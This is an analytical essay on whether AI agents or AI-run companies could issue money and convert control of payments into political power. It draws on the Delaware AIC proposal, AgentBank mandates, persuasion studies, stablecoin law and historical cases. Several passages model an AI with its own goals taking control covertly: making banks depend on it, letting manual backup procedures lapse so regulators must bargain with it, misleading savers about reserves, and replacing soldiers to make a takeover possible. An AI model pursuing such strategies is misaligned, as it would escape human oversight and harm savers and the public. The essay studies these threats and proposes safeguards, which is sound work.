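Xu wants AI agents to become "economic peers" of humans, with their own identities, wallets and records of past work. An agent would offer lenders its reputation as security, because it has no house or salary for them to seize. A customer would put payment for a job into a blockchain program, which would release the money when the agent proved it had finished.

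This could work for jobs that a program can check, such as a calculation. It would work less well for a dollar-backed coin, because a program cannot check whether a bank account still holds the reserves and has to rely on someone's report. Reputation is also weak security if an agent can abandon a bad record and start again under a new identity. People could protect themselves by refusing to trust newcomers, but this would make it harder for an honest new issuer to start.

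Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering a new type of company for AI agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) proposes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily business an AI agent would run. The company could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, but would need one human or corporate member (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The argument for the plan, published in Fortune (2026), is that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct visible and gives the courts somebody to hold liable for damages. Stan notes a conflict of interest, since one of the two authors would run the programme and the other founded a company that is building it.

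The plan is still a proposal, and Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027. In October the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies transparency as a large open question. According to an online summary of *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, the test would end after 30 months, the state could dissolve a company, and banking would be excluded. If the summary is right about banking, such a company could own money but probably not issue it.

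Legal identity could also make an AI issuer riskier for its customers. The economist Claudio Zucca points out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create. An owner could divide a business among many of them, each with too little capital to pay for the harm it caused. Many would also run on the same model, so one defect could affect them all at once. A saver who spread $1,000 among ten AI-run coins for safety could still lose most of it in a day.

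### Permission to spend

An agent can be useful without owning anything. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a business should keep its money in one place and give its agents only the authority to make approved payments.

*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) shows how a blockchain program could enforce limits on an AI agent's payments. For each agent, the account owner registers a mandate that sets a limit per payment, a spending limit per period and a list of permitted recipients. The owner can cancel the mandate at any time. The program checks each payment against the mandate, so the limits hold even if the AI model has bad goals or somebody has tricked it.

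Xiang and colleagues prove that an attacker who gets control of an agent's key can spend at most the smaller of the money available in the account and *l*(*n* + 1), where *l* is the allowance per period and *n* is the number of periods, rounded up, before the owner cancels the mandate. If the allowance is $100 a day and the owner cancels after two and a half days, the attacker could spend at most $400. The proof assumes that the program works correctly.

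Mandates protect individual owners better than they protect owners as a group. If 10 million people each let the same AI model spend $100 a day, that model could direct up to $1 billion a day. The model could not keep the money, but it could send a large share through one payment network without breaking any mandate. Somebody would have to compare payments across many users to notice this.

AgentBank would also pool its customers' money and invest part of it. In simulations, this reduced idle money by 52 to 77 percent compared with separate wallets for each agent. But it creates the usual risk of a run, and software can withdraw money much faster than people can. According to Payment Expert (2026), the IMF is also concerned that agents built on similar models might all react to the same signal at once.

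### Managing a bank's cash

AI systems may be able to do much of the work of running a payment business. Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested one part of this work in a BIS working paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*. Banks settle large payments with each other throughout the day, and a cash manager at each bank decides how much money to set aside and which payments to send first. Setting aside more money reduces payment delays but costs the bank more.

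The researchers described three simple situations to o3, an OpenAI model, and asked what it would do. They ran each situation ten times, in a new conversation each time.

| Situation | o3's usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available and two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment may come next | Delay both | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, with $1 and $2 payments waiting; a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
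| Choose how much to set aside for three periods, at a cost of 1.5%, when incoming money is very likely | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The third answer was good. Setting aside $5 cost 7.5 cents and left about a 2 percent chance of running short, while setting aside $10 would have cost 15 cents. Aldasoro and Desai call the second answer "not fully optimal". Sending the $2 payment instead would have left the bank just as dependent on the incoming $2 to cover the urgent payment.

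In the first situation, o3 delayed both payments in every run, even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5 percent. It is hard to judge whether this was prudent or too cautious, because the researchers did not tell o3 what a delay would cost.

A newer version of ChatGPT also completed an online questionnaire by itself. When a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million ordered several transfers of $50 million, the model tended to ask for human help.

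These tests were easy because they involved only one AI, no real money, no other banks reacting to its choices and nobody trying to deceive it. But o3 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. So a lack of skill at routine cash management seems unlikely to keep AI systems out of payments for long.

A bank might then put an AI in charge of this work. The AI would avoid most of the barriers an independent issuer faces, because the bank already has a licence, reserves and customers who trust it. The bank could also replace the AI, at least at first. But Aldasoro and Desai warn that staff may lose their skills as they rely on AI, and that many banks may come to depend on a few suppliers. After ten years, a bank might have nobody on its staff who could do the job, and every available replacement system might use the same model. An AI with its own goals would have a much better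 chance of controlling payments this way than by launching a coin.

### Persuading people to hold a money

An AI issuer would also need to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems changed people's views on British policy issues more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them.

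In the experiment most relevant to money, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted by text with an AI, some chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and some had a chat about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

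Speed seems to explain much of the AI's advantage, at least in the policy conversations. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which would help an issuer willing to mislead people about its reserves.

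Persuading donors resembles persuading people to try a new money, since both groups have to trust that somebody will use their funds as promised. Persuading people to keep holding the money is different. Donors gave up at most £1, which they had just received, while savers might risk a month's wages. Unlike donors, who decided once, savers can change their minds every day. A coin is also useful for payments only if other people accept it, whereas a donation is useful whatever other people do.

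The effects of persuasion also faded. When researchers invited participants to donate again about four and a half months later, they could not detect any effect of the earlier conversation. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An issuer would therefore have to keep persuading people, or run a short campaign that wins enough users to pass the critical share, after which network effects would keep them. El Salvador's $30 bitcoin bonus shows how hard it can be to do this with a short campaign.

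Rivals could also use persuasive AI. A competitor's chatbot might convince holders that a coin was unsafe, and a few worried people can start a run. Frightening people into redeeming a coin for dollars is probably easier than persuading them to give up dollars for it. The AI's persuasive skill might be more valuable with a smaller audience, such as the bank managers who decide how much authority to give it, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

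### Breaking a money's security

L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* notes that online payments rely on cryptographic algorithms for security. One important tool is the digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. A bank can use signatures to confirm who sent an instruction, and a blockchain uses them to decide who may move a coin. If someone without the key could produce valid signatures, settlement would still be final even if the wrong person had ordered it.

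AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in this mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, did not say which algorithms were affected, and are keeping their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

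An AI that could break a currency's security might be able to steal some of it, but it would not become the issuer. People value a coin because they believe only its owner can spend it. Suppose an attacker took 5 percent of a cryptocurrency worth $100 billion. The stolen coins would be worth $5 billion at the original price, but only $500 million if the theft made the price fall by 90 percent. The other holders would then lose about $85 billion and have good reason to stop using the currency.

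A stablecoin thief would have even less control. The issuer would still have the reserves and could freeze the stolen coins, suspend redemptions and use earlier records to replace honest holders' coins. People who needed to pay their rent that week could suffer badly, but they would turn to the issuer or the government for help rather than to the thief.

Something similar happened in Portugal in 1925, when Artur Alves dos Reis used forged contracts to get a British printer to produce genuine-looking 500-escudo notes worth nearly 1 percent of the country's GDP. He used some of the money to buy shares in the Bank of Portugal, which issued the currency, hoping to control the bank. The bank discovered the fraud that December, withdrew all its 500-escudo notes and exchanged the public's for others. The scheme lasted about a year because the notes looked real and people kept trusting them. So a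 secret theft might pay for other kinds of power for a while, but only as long as it didn't damage trust in the currency.

Whoever first learns of a weakness in older payment systems might gain more from selling protection than from stealing. If people began to fear that those systems were unsafe, a company with a secure network could attract users who would never have switched for lower fees. But this advantage would be hard to keep, because banks and rival issuers can also adopt the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are public. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) they and six other large technology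 companies urge everyone else to move as soon as possible.

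## How governments limit private money

A company or an AI system that solved the commercial problems of launching its own money would still need governments to tolerate it, or a way to operate without their permission. Governments have stopped large private payment projects before, or brought them under control, but some of their methods work only while few people depend on the money.

### What a government can do

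A government can require people to pay taxes in its own currency. This creates demand for the currency, but people don't have to hold much of it. Suppose a country with a GDP of $100 billion collects a third of it in taxes, and people keep all their money in a company's coin until the day before they pay. On average they would hold about $91 million of the official currency, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP.

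Tax rules can also make a rival money inconvenient to use. The United States treats digital assets as property, so anyone who pays with a coin that has risen in value owes tax on the gain. A customer who bought 50 units for $50 and spent them on shoes when they were worth $60 would have to report a $10 gain. Dollar stablecoins rarely produce a gain, but a company's own unit could produce a gain or loss with every purchase.

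The US Congress used a tax to drive one form of private money nearly out of circulation. In 1865 it imposed a 10 percent tax on the notes of state-chartered banks, which competed with those of the new national banks. State banknotes in circulation fell from about $143 million that year to about $4 million in 1867. The state banks recovered by offering deposits that customers could spend by cheque, which the tax did not cover.

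Legal tender is money that a creditor must accept for a debt. In most countries a shop and its customer can still agree to use something else, so legal tender status alone does little to stop a private money. Governments have a stronger power, which is to override the payment terms in contracts. Many American bonds promised repayment in gold until Congress cancelled those promises in 1933. The government then raised the price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, and the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1935. A lender whose contract promised an ounce of gold got $20.67 in paper money, which bought about 0.59 ounces at the new price. A government could do the same to contracts that set rents and wages in an AI company's currency.

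Most governments require a licence to issue redeemable money, and central banks decide who may settle payments directly with them. The Federal Reserve refused an account to Custodia, a Wyoming bank for crypto businesses, in January 2023, and a federal judge upheld the refusal the next year. A bank without an account has to settle through another bank that has one, and the other bank can end the relationship. Governments can also restrict what issuers do with their reserves, or build a public alternative, as Brazil did with Pix.

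### Libra

Facebook announced Libra, a new digital currency, on 18 June 2019. An association in Geneva would run it, with 28 founding members including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber. Facebook, which had about 2.4 billion monthly users, had written the software and planned to put a Libra wallet in its messaging apps.

Libra differed from a dollar stablecoin in its unit of account. A reserve of bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies would back the coins, and their value would move with that basket. Facebook told a German legislator that half the basket would be in dollars and the rest in euros, yen, pounds and Singapore dollars. If those four currencies all rose by 10 percent against the dollar, $100 of Libra would rise to $105. The association would use the interest on the reserve to pay its costs and then dividends to its early investors, and users would receive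 none. If every Facebook user had kept $100 in Libra, the reserve would have been $240 billion, and at 2 percent it would have earned $4.8 billion a year.

Regulators worried that people in countries with weak currencies would switch to Libra, leaving their central banks with little influence. A run on Libra could also have forced the Libra Association to sell several governments' debt at once, and criminals might have used wallets that did not check identities. Few officials wanted to trust Facebook with payment records. The Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in July 2019 over its handling of users' data.

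Government officials held back Libra, Facebook's proposed digital currency, without any legislature banning it. Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 2019 that the project could not go forward until it had dealt with concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. In September, France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that France would not allow Libra on European soil. On 8 October, two US senators warned the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that taking part would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. All three companies left the project three days later, and PayPal had already left. Mark Zuckerberg then promised Congress that Facebook would not help to launch Libra anywhere until American regulators approved.

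The association tried to meet the objections. In April 2020 it proposed separate coins for single currencies, which would have left control of a Libra dollar's value with the Federal Reserve. It renamed itself Diem that December. In 2021 it gave up its application for a Swiss licence and planned to issue a dollar coin through Silvergate, a California bank that the Federal Reserve supervised. According to David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, the Federal Reserve told the participating banks that it could not stop them but was not comfortable with a launch. Marcus has a reason to blame the government, but Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, also said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead. Diem sold its assets to Silvergate in January 2022 for about $182 million.

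The Federal Reserve's reluctance was probably decisive, because Silvergate depended on its supervisor for everything else it did. Visa and Mastercard had also dropped Libra, a small project for them, to protect their main business, much as banks do when they face American sanctions. But Libra was easy to stop because nobody yet held a balance in it or needed it to pay rent. The case is good evidence that governments can keep a private money from starting, but weak evidence that they can remove one people already use.

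### Alipay and WeChat Pay

China's government faced two private payment services that its citizens used every day. The online retailer Alibaba started Alipay in 2004 to hold buyers' money until their goods arrived, and Tencent added payments to its messaging app, WeChat, in 2013. Consultants estimated that by 2020 Alipay handled about 55 percent of China's mobile payments by value and Tencent about 39 percent. Alipay carried about $17 trillion in the year to June 2020, more than Visa's networks carried five years later.

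Both companies kept customers' balances at commercial banks and earned interest on them. They also had direct connections to many banks, so the central bank could see little of who was paying whom. The authorities changed this in stages:

| Date | What the authorities did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Made payment apps reach banks through a new clearing company, NetsUnion, in which the central bank has a large stake | The central bank could see the payments |
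| January 2019 | Made payment companies keep all customer balances at the central bank | The companies lost most of the interest |
| November 2020 | Halted the stock market listing of Ant, the Alibaba affiliate that owns Alipay | Ant did not raise about $34 billion |
| April 2021 | Told Ant to become a financial holding company | The central bank gained more control over the whole group |
| July 2023 | Fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and Tencent's payment company about 3 billion | Officials signalled that the campaign was largely over |

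In 2017, China began requiring payment companies to hand over customers' balances to the central bank, starting with about a fifth of the money. The total eventually came to well over a trillion yuan. If commercial banks had paid 2 percent on 1.5 trillion yuan, the companies would have earned 30 billion yuan a year. The central bank at first paid nothing and later paid 0.35 percent, or about 5 billion yuan. Customers could keep making payments as before, so they had little reason to object.

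The halting of Ant's stock market listing had more to do with lending than with payments. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and criticized financial regulators. On 2 November officials summoned Ma and published a draft rule that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks. The amount Ant had to fund would have risen from about 34 billion yuan to about 510 billion. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have valued Ant at more than $300 billion. A share buyback in 2023 valued it at about $79 billion, and Ma had given up control by then.

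Alipay and WeChat Pay still dominate mobile payments in China. According to the central bank, the state's digital yuan had handled 3.48 billion transactions by November 2025, after more than five years of trials. Brazilians make more than twice that many Pix payments in a month. The Chinese authorities took control of the money and the connections behind the private apps without winning back their users. They could do this partly because, as Roubini points out, both services still rely on links to bank deposits.

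China's treatment of its payment companies is a closer precedent than Libra for an AI company with a popular payment service, because the government weakened the companies without cutting off their customers. But the Chinese government can order banks and courts to do things that an elected government would have to argue for. In another country, a company with good lawyers might have delayed the same measures for years.

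### The GENIUS Act

The United States had no federal stablecoin law when Facebook announced Libra, but Congress passed the *GENIUS Act* in 2025. The act makes it a crime to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without approval, and anyone who knowingly takes part faces up to five years in prison. From July 2028, exchanges and similar businesses may sell Americans only coins from approved issuers or from foreign issuers that meet certain conditions. Banks may not settle with each other in an unapproved coin.

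An approved issuer must hold at least one dollar of reserves for each dollar of coins, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) explains. The reserves can include cash, bank deposits and Treasury debt that matures within 93 days, and the issuer can use them for little except redeeming coins. Tether's gold and bitcoin would not count, and an AI company could not spend the reserves on data centres. Issuers must publish their redemption procedures and regular reports on their reserves, and those with more than $50 billion of coins must have their accounts audited. If an issuer goes bankrupt, coin holders are repaid before its other creditors, but their coins are not federally insured.

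These rules limit what an issuer can do with people's money, but they also make the money safer. Someone who wouldn't trust an AI company's promise alone might accept a coin with regulated reserves, so the rules could help the company win users.

Stablecoin issuers may not pay interest to holders, but the Congressional Research Service notes that exchanges may pay it to their customers. Suppose an issuer earns $40 a year on the reserves behind $1,000 of coins and pays $24 to an exchange, which passes $20 on to the customer. The customer earns 2 percent even though the issuer has paid holders nothing. An AI company might instead offer free use of its assistant to people who keep a balance, and regulators would have to decide whether that counted as interest. Radar Digital's *OCC finalizes GENIUS Act rules for stablecoins in the US* (2026) reports that existing rewards programmes get no automatic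 protection and that regulators will assess them individually.

Issuers must also be able to seize, freeze or destroy coins when a court or federal agency lawfully orders it. The order must identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to appeal. If an AI locked its coin's program so that nobody could change it, nobody could carry out such an order, and the coin would be kept off American exchanges. The requirement also gives every approved issuer a tool it could misuse against its critics.

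The act exempts direct transfers between two individuals acting on their own behalf. It does not mention AI agents, and its definition of a "person" covers humans and organizations. If an AI issued a coin by itself, prosecutors would probably have to look for people who knowingly helped, such as those who supplied its computers.

A publicly traded company whose main business is not finance can issue a coin only if the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation all agree that it poses no risk to the financial system. Any one of them could therefore block a coin like Libra. According to *The GENIUS Act*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, an issuer may also do little besides issue and redeem coins and look after coins and reserves. An AI company would therefore need a separate subsidiary for its coin.

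Privately held companies outside finance do not need the unanimous vote, so an AI company could apply before going public. It could also pay an approved issuer to create a coin with the AI company's brand, while the AI company kept control of the wallet and the software that chooses how users pay.

The act also makes it harder for American regulators to stop a project by delaying it, as they did with Diem. If they do not act on an application within 120 days, it counts as approved. They have to justify a refusal, and the applicant can appeal. An AI company that met the written requirements might be harder to turn away than Facebook was.

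The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which will supervise many of the issuers, published its main rules in October 2026. They take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), but the rules on money laundering and sanctions will come later. In a press release carried by Traders Magazine as *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule* (2026), the OCC compared the GENIUS Act to a law from Abraham Lincoln's presidency, when Congress set out to replace state banknotes.

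An issuer might avoid the GENIUS Act by choosing another form of money, as with the tax on state banknotes. The act covers only coins that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money. It would not cover a coin tied to the changing price of computing, such as ClawCoin, though securities or commodities law might. Congress has not settled how to regulate such assets. The Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill, failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). Banks and exchanges now hope for answers from securities and commodities regulators, as PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) reports.

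### Europe's cap and the digital euro

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied to stablecoins since June 2024, limits how much people can use foreign-currency stablecoins for payments. If people in the euro area make more than 1 million payments a day with a dollar stablecoin, worth more than €200 million a day, on average over a quarter, the issuer must stop creating the coin and give its regulator a plan to bring use back below those levels. Trades between the stablecoin and other crypto-assets do not count. The value limit is low, at about €0.57 a day for each person in the euro area.

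The cap applies only when an issuer exceeds both limits, so very small payments might escape it. If AI agents made 100 million one-cent payments a day, they would far exceed the limit on number, but the total would be only €1 million. If the same agents began to buy plane tickets and groceries with the coin on a large scale, the issuer would have to stop issuing it. The issuer could avoid the cap by issuing a euro coin instead, but that would leave monetary control with the European Central Bank (ECB). MiCA also forbids both issuers and exchanges to pay interest on these coins, which closes a gap in the American law.

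The ECB is preparing a digital euro as a public alternative. Reuters' *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) describes it as a way to make the euro area less reliant on American credit cards. International card networks carry about two-thirds of the area's card transactions, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Plans 2027 Digital Euro Pilot* (2026). Piero Cipollone of the ECB's executive board says small merchants can pay up to four times the fees that large ones pay.

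Lawmakers are still negotiating the law needed for a digital euro. The European Parliament voted by 416 to 169 in July 2026 to start talks with member governments, according to its *Digital euro* (2026). Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reports a pledge to agree the law by the end of the year. A pilot should begin in the second half of 2027 with 36 payment companies. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that the pilot's users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks. If the law is ready in time, the ECB could issue the first digital euros in 2029.

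The version of the digital euro that a European Parliament committee approved in June 2026 would pay no interest, limit how much each person could hold and forbid companies to keep a balance for more than 24 hours, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*. These limits would protect banks from losing deposits, but they would also make the digital euro a poor competitor for people's savings, so it would do little to win them back if an AI company's coin became a popular way to save.

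A 2029 launch would come ten years after Facebook announced Libra. Cong and Mayer argue that governments tend to improve their money too late because they care how many people use it, but not how much users benefit from improvements. Unless the law prohibited it, an AI company could add a coin to an assistant with a billion users much sooner.

### Weak states and open borders

Governments of countries with weak currencies have sometimes struggled to control private money, although some economists expect governments to keep control of money whatever companies do. Nigeria had much more trouble changing what its citizens did than punishing a company's staff. In February 2021 its central bank told banks to close the accounts of customers who traded cryptocurrencies, and that October it launched its own digital currency, the eNaira. People began to trade cryptocurrencies directly with each other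 instead. The IMF found that 98.5 percent of eNaira wallets went unused in a typical week, and the central bank lifted the banking ban in December 2023. Two months later the authorities detained two executives of the crypto exchange Binance who had come to Nigeria for talks.

The European Union has limited private money more successfully on exchanges than in private wallets. Tether did not seek approval for its stablecoin, USDT, under MiCA, the EU's crypto regulation, and large exchanges had stopped offering USDT to European customers by early 2025. Europeans who already had USDT in their own wallets could still spend it with anyone who accepted it.

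Governments can enforce the law more easily against issuers of dollar stablecoins than against users, because issuers have to keep their dollar reserves somewhere. If the reserves are Treasury bills held in New York, the United States can freeze them, but a country such as Nigeria can't. A weak country's best protection against an AI company's dollar stablecoin might therefore be an American court order, but the American government might prefer the stablecoin to succeed.

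### Governments that need the issuer's money

Stablecoin issuers buy a lot of US government debt. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has cited a forecast that stablecoins could grow to $3.7 trillion by the end of the decade. If an AI company bought $1 trillion of Treasury bills, and this lowered the interest rate on $6 trillion of such bills by 0.1 percentage points, the government would save $6 billion a year. That would give it a reason to treat the company well, but the saving is less than 1 percent of the government's interest costs, which is hardly enough to make it obey the company.

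Popular dollar stablecoins also reduce the government's need for a digital dollar of its own, as Cong and Mayer find. Going without one could be sensible while several issuers compete, but if one company later took over the market, the government would have no public network ready to replace the company's.

The government would depend most on the issuer in a crisis. Roubini mentions European fears of a "doom loop" between governments and stablecoin issuers. If people lost confidence in a coin and redeemed it, the issuer would have to sell government debt quickly, which would raise the government's borrowing costs. Doubts about the government's debt could in turn frighten coin holders. A finance minister might then rescue the issuer on generous terms.

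In 1694 England's government gave the Bank of England a charter in return for a £1.2 million loan from the bank's investors to pay for a war. The bank kept its privileges under private ownership until 1946, partly because governments kept wanting its loans. Its position was very durable, but it gradually became an arm of the state and did not come to rule it.

### Too important to close

A company might try to grow so quickly that closing its network would hurt the country more than leaving it alone. The damage would depend on how soon people could pay in another way. A country with a GDP of $100 billion produces about $274 million a day. If a shutdown stopped a fifth of that output, the country would lose about $1.6 billion over 30 days, but only about $160 million if a backup network restored payments in three days.

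Governments sometimes accept severe disruption. In November 2016, India's government cancelled 86 percent of the country's cash by value, with a few hours' notice. Economists estimated that this lowered growth that quarter by at least 2 percentage points. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, still won the next national election. A leader who believed that an AI company threatened the state might well take a similar risk.

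India has been cautious about limiting payment apps. In 2020 the organization that runs UPI, the national instant payment system, capped each app's share of UPI payments at 30 percent. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay were both above the cap, and enforcing it would have meant turning customers away. The organization postponed the deadline for complying in 2022 and again in 2024, when PhonePe handled nearly half of UPI payments. This is good evidence that companies with popular apps can delay rules they dislike, but weaker evidence that they could defy a determined government, since both apps depend on a network these companies do not own.

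A government can also keep a network running and replace the people in charge. American regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and its customers had access to their deposits the following Monday. The bank's shareholders lost their investment. Running a network that is too important to close might therefore protect a company's owners less than they expect.

To take over a payment company, a government needs people who know how to run it. If an AI did nearly all the work on computers in another country, officials could seize the company's licence and reserves and still be unable to process the next day's payments. They might then have to bargain with whoever controlled the AI. An AI acting on its own could create this dependence without openly defying anyone, for example by letting the manual procedures fall out of date. Regulators could guard against this by making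 the company run the network without the AI for one day each year. If payments failed, regulators would discover the problem before they needed to take over.

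## Whether control of money turns into control of a country

The last two steps of the argument are that control of money turns into political power, and that this power survives resistance. Each step can be tested against a historical case. In France, a banker gained control of the country's money, taxes and public debt. In Panama, a foreign government that controlled the country's money tried to use that control to remove the country's ruler.

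### John Law in France

Louis XIV died in 1715 and left debts about as large as a year of France's output. His heir was five years old, so the duke of Orléans governed as regent. The regent was open to new ideas about money, and John Law had some. Law was a Scottish gambler and economist who had fled London after killing a man in a duel. Velde (2003), in *Government Equity and Money*, describes how Law's bank and trading company took over one part of the state's finances after another:

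| Date | What Law gained |
|---|---|
| May 1716 | Permission to open a private bank that issued notes |
| April 1717 | A decree that people could pay taxes in the notes |
| December 1718 | The bank became royal property, with Law still in charge |
| July 1719 | The right to run the mints |
| August 1719 | Collection of most taxes, and a plan to refinance the whole national debt |
| January 1720 | The post of finance minister |
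| February 1720 | A merger of the bank with the company |

By then the company collected about 90 percent of French taxes and was replacing the king's other creditors. To protect his notes, Law also made it illegal from February 1720 to own more than 500 livres in gold and silver coin.

Law had persuaded the government's creditors to exchange their bonds for company shares, so he needed the share price to stay high. In March 1720 the company offered to buy any share for 9,000 livres in notes. By late May it had spent about 1.2 billion livres on 27 percent of its own shares, and the amount of notes had roughly doubled to 2.1 billion. On 21 May Law announced that the notes would lose half their value in stages. The public was furious, and six days later the government withdrew the decree. It then dismissed Law and put him under house arrest.

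The regent took Law back within days, probably because nobody else understood the System well enough to save it. But Law couldn't save it either. By late November, notes with a face value of 973 million livres were worth about 120 million in silver coin, and in December he left France. The state recovered what it had handed over. Gold and silver returned as currency, the company went back to trading, and interest on the public debt was 84 million livres a year in 1726, close to the 87 million of 1715.

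Law got further than any AI company is likely to get soon, but his power came from the regent, who had granted the monopolies and could take them away. The regent's dependence on Law's knowledge kept Law in office for six more months, but it did not let Law give the regent orders. A more careful banker might have lasted longer, but royal advisers had objected in 1715 that an absolute king would always be tempted to raid a bank, as Velde recounts in *Law's System*. Law answered that an enlightened prince would see the long-term gains from leaving it alone. Neither side seems to have worried that the bank might overpower the king.

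### Panama in 1988 and 1989

Panama used the US dollar, so it could not print money or devalue its currency, according to Country Studies, a series of handbooks on individual countries. In February 1988 two American grand juries indicted General Manuel Noriega, the head of Panama's armed forces, for drug trafficking. Panama's president tried to dismiss Noriega, but the National Assembly, which Noriega dominated, removed the president instead. The United States then froze about $50 million of the Panamanian government's money. In April it banned American payments to the regime.

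The effects were immediate because Panama kept its reserves in the United States. A legal action froze a $10 million transfer meant for local banks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Squeeze on Noriega Triggers Bank Crisis*. The banks closed on 3 March. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reports that depositors could withdraw nothing for more than nine weeks, and then only a quarter of their checking balances and $50 of their savings. In the meantime, people bartered or used whatever cash they had.

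Output per person in Panama fell by 19 percent in 1988 and investment by 60 percent, according to ECLAC's *Panama* (1988), a United Nations survey. GAO (1989), the US Congress's audit office, found that unemployment had doubled to 23 percent and that the regime had lost $480 million in revenue. Strikes and capital flight had begun in 1987, so American measures did not cause all of this. In the National Intelligence Council's *Economic Actions Against Panama* (1988), US intelligence agencies attributed about half of the fall in government revenue to the American measures.

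Noriega stayed in power by protecting his soldiers and supporters from hardship while others suffered. By September 1988 the soldiers had not missed a paycheck, though some paychecks had come late. Suppose a government takes in and spends $100 a month, with $10 going to the army. If it loses half its revenue, it still has five times what it needs to pay the soldiers. The regime also seized 600 tons of flour to provide bread for its supporters and gave them bags of staple foods, according to the CIA's *Panama* (1988).

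The government even found a substitute for dollars. It paid workers and suppliers with cheques in various denominations and refused to cash some of them. People passed these cheques on at full value, like banknotes. Something similar had happened in Ireland in 1970, when a strike closed the main banks for about six months and people accepted each other's uncleared cheques. A country that loses its payment system can therefore improvise another, at least for a while. The National Intelligence Council warned that people might reject Panama's cheques if the government wrote too many.

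Panamanian officers tried to overthrow Noriega in March 1988 and October 1989, but both attempts failed. The United States invaded on 20 December 1989 with more than 20,000 troops, and Noriega surrendered two weeks later.

Panama is good evidence that somebody who controls a country's money can wreck its economy without being able to choose its government. It is an imperfect test because the United States exempted some American companies, and dollars still came in through a free-trade zone. The United States was also demanding something Noriega could hardly accept, since giving up power might have meant an American prison. An AI company that used the same pressure to get only a tax exemption might have got it quickly.

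### Money as an enforceable claim

Law and Noriega illustrate a general objection to the idea of taking over a country through its money. Money is a claim that has value only if other people honour it. A company whose records show that it owns a billion dollars, a data centre and a port still needs courts to recognize its ownership and police to remove anyone who disagrees. The people who command the police can change their minds. The Knights Templar, a military order that also acted as bankers, looked after the French king's treasury in Paris. In 1307 Philip IV had every Templar in France arrested and took much of their wealth.

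Police and soldiers want to be paid, so an issuer could try to buy their loyalty or stop their wages. But a government can also pay them with its own promises, food and confiscated property. An issuer would therefore probably struggle to turn control of money into control of a country where the state can keep the loyalty of a fairly small number of armed people. It would have a better chance where the state is already falling apart.

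### When AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers

The best reply to this objection is that it depends on people who can refuse orders, and AI might replace them. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but the troops they had sent did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. The coup might have succeeded if machines that obeyed one person had surrounded the building.

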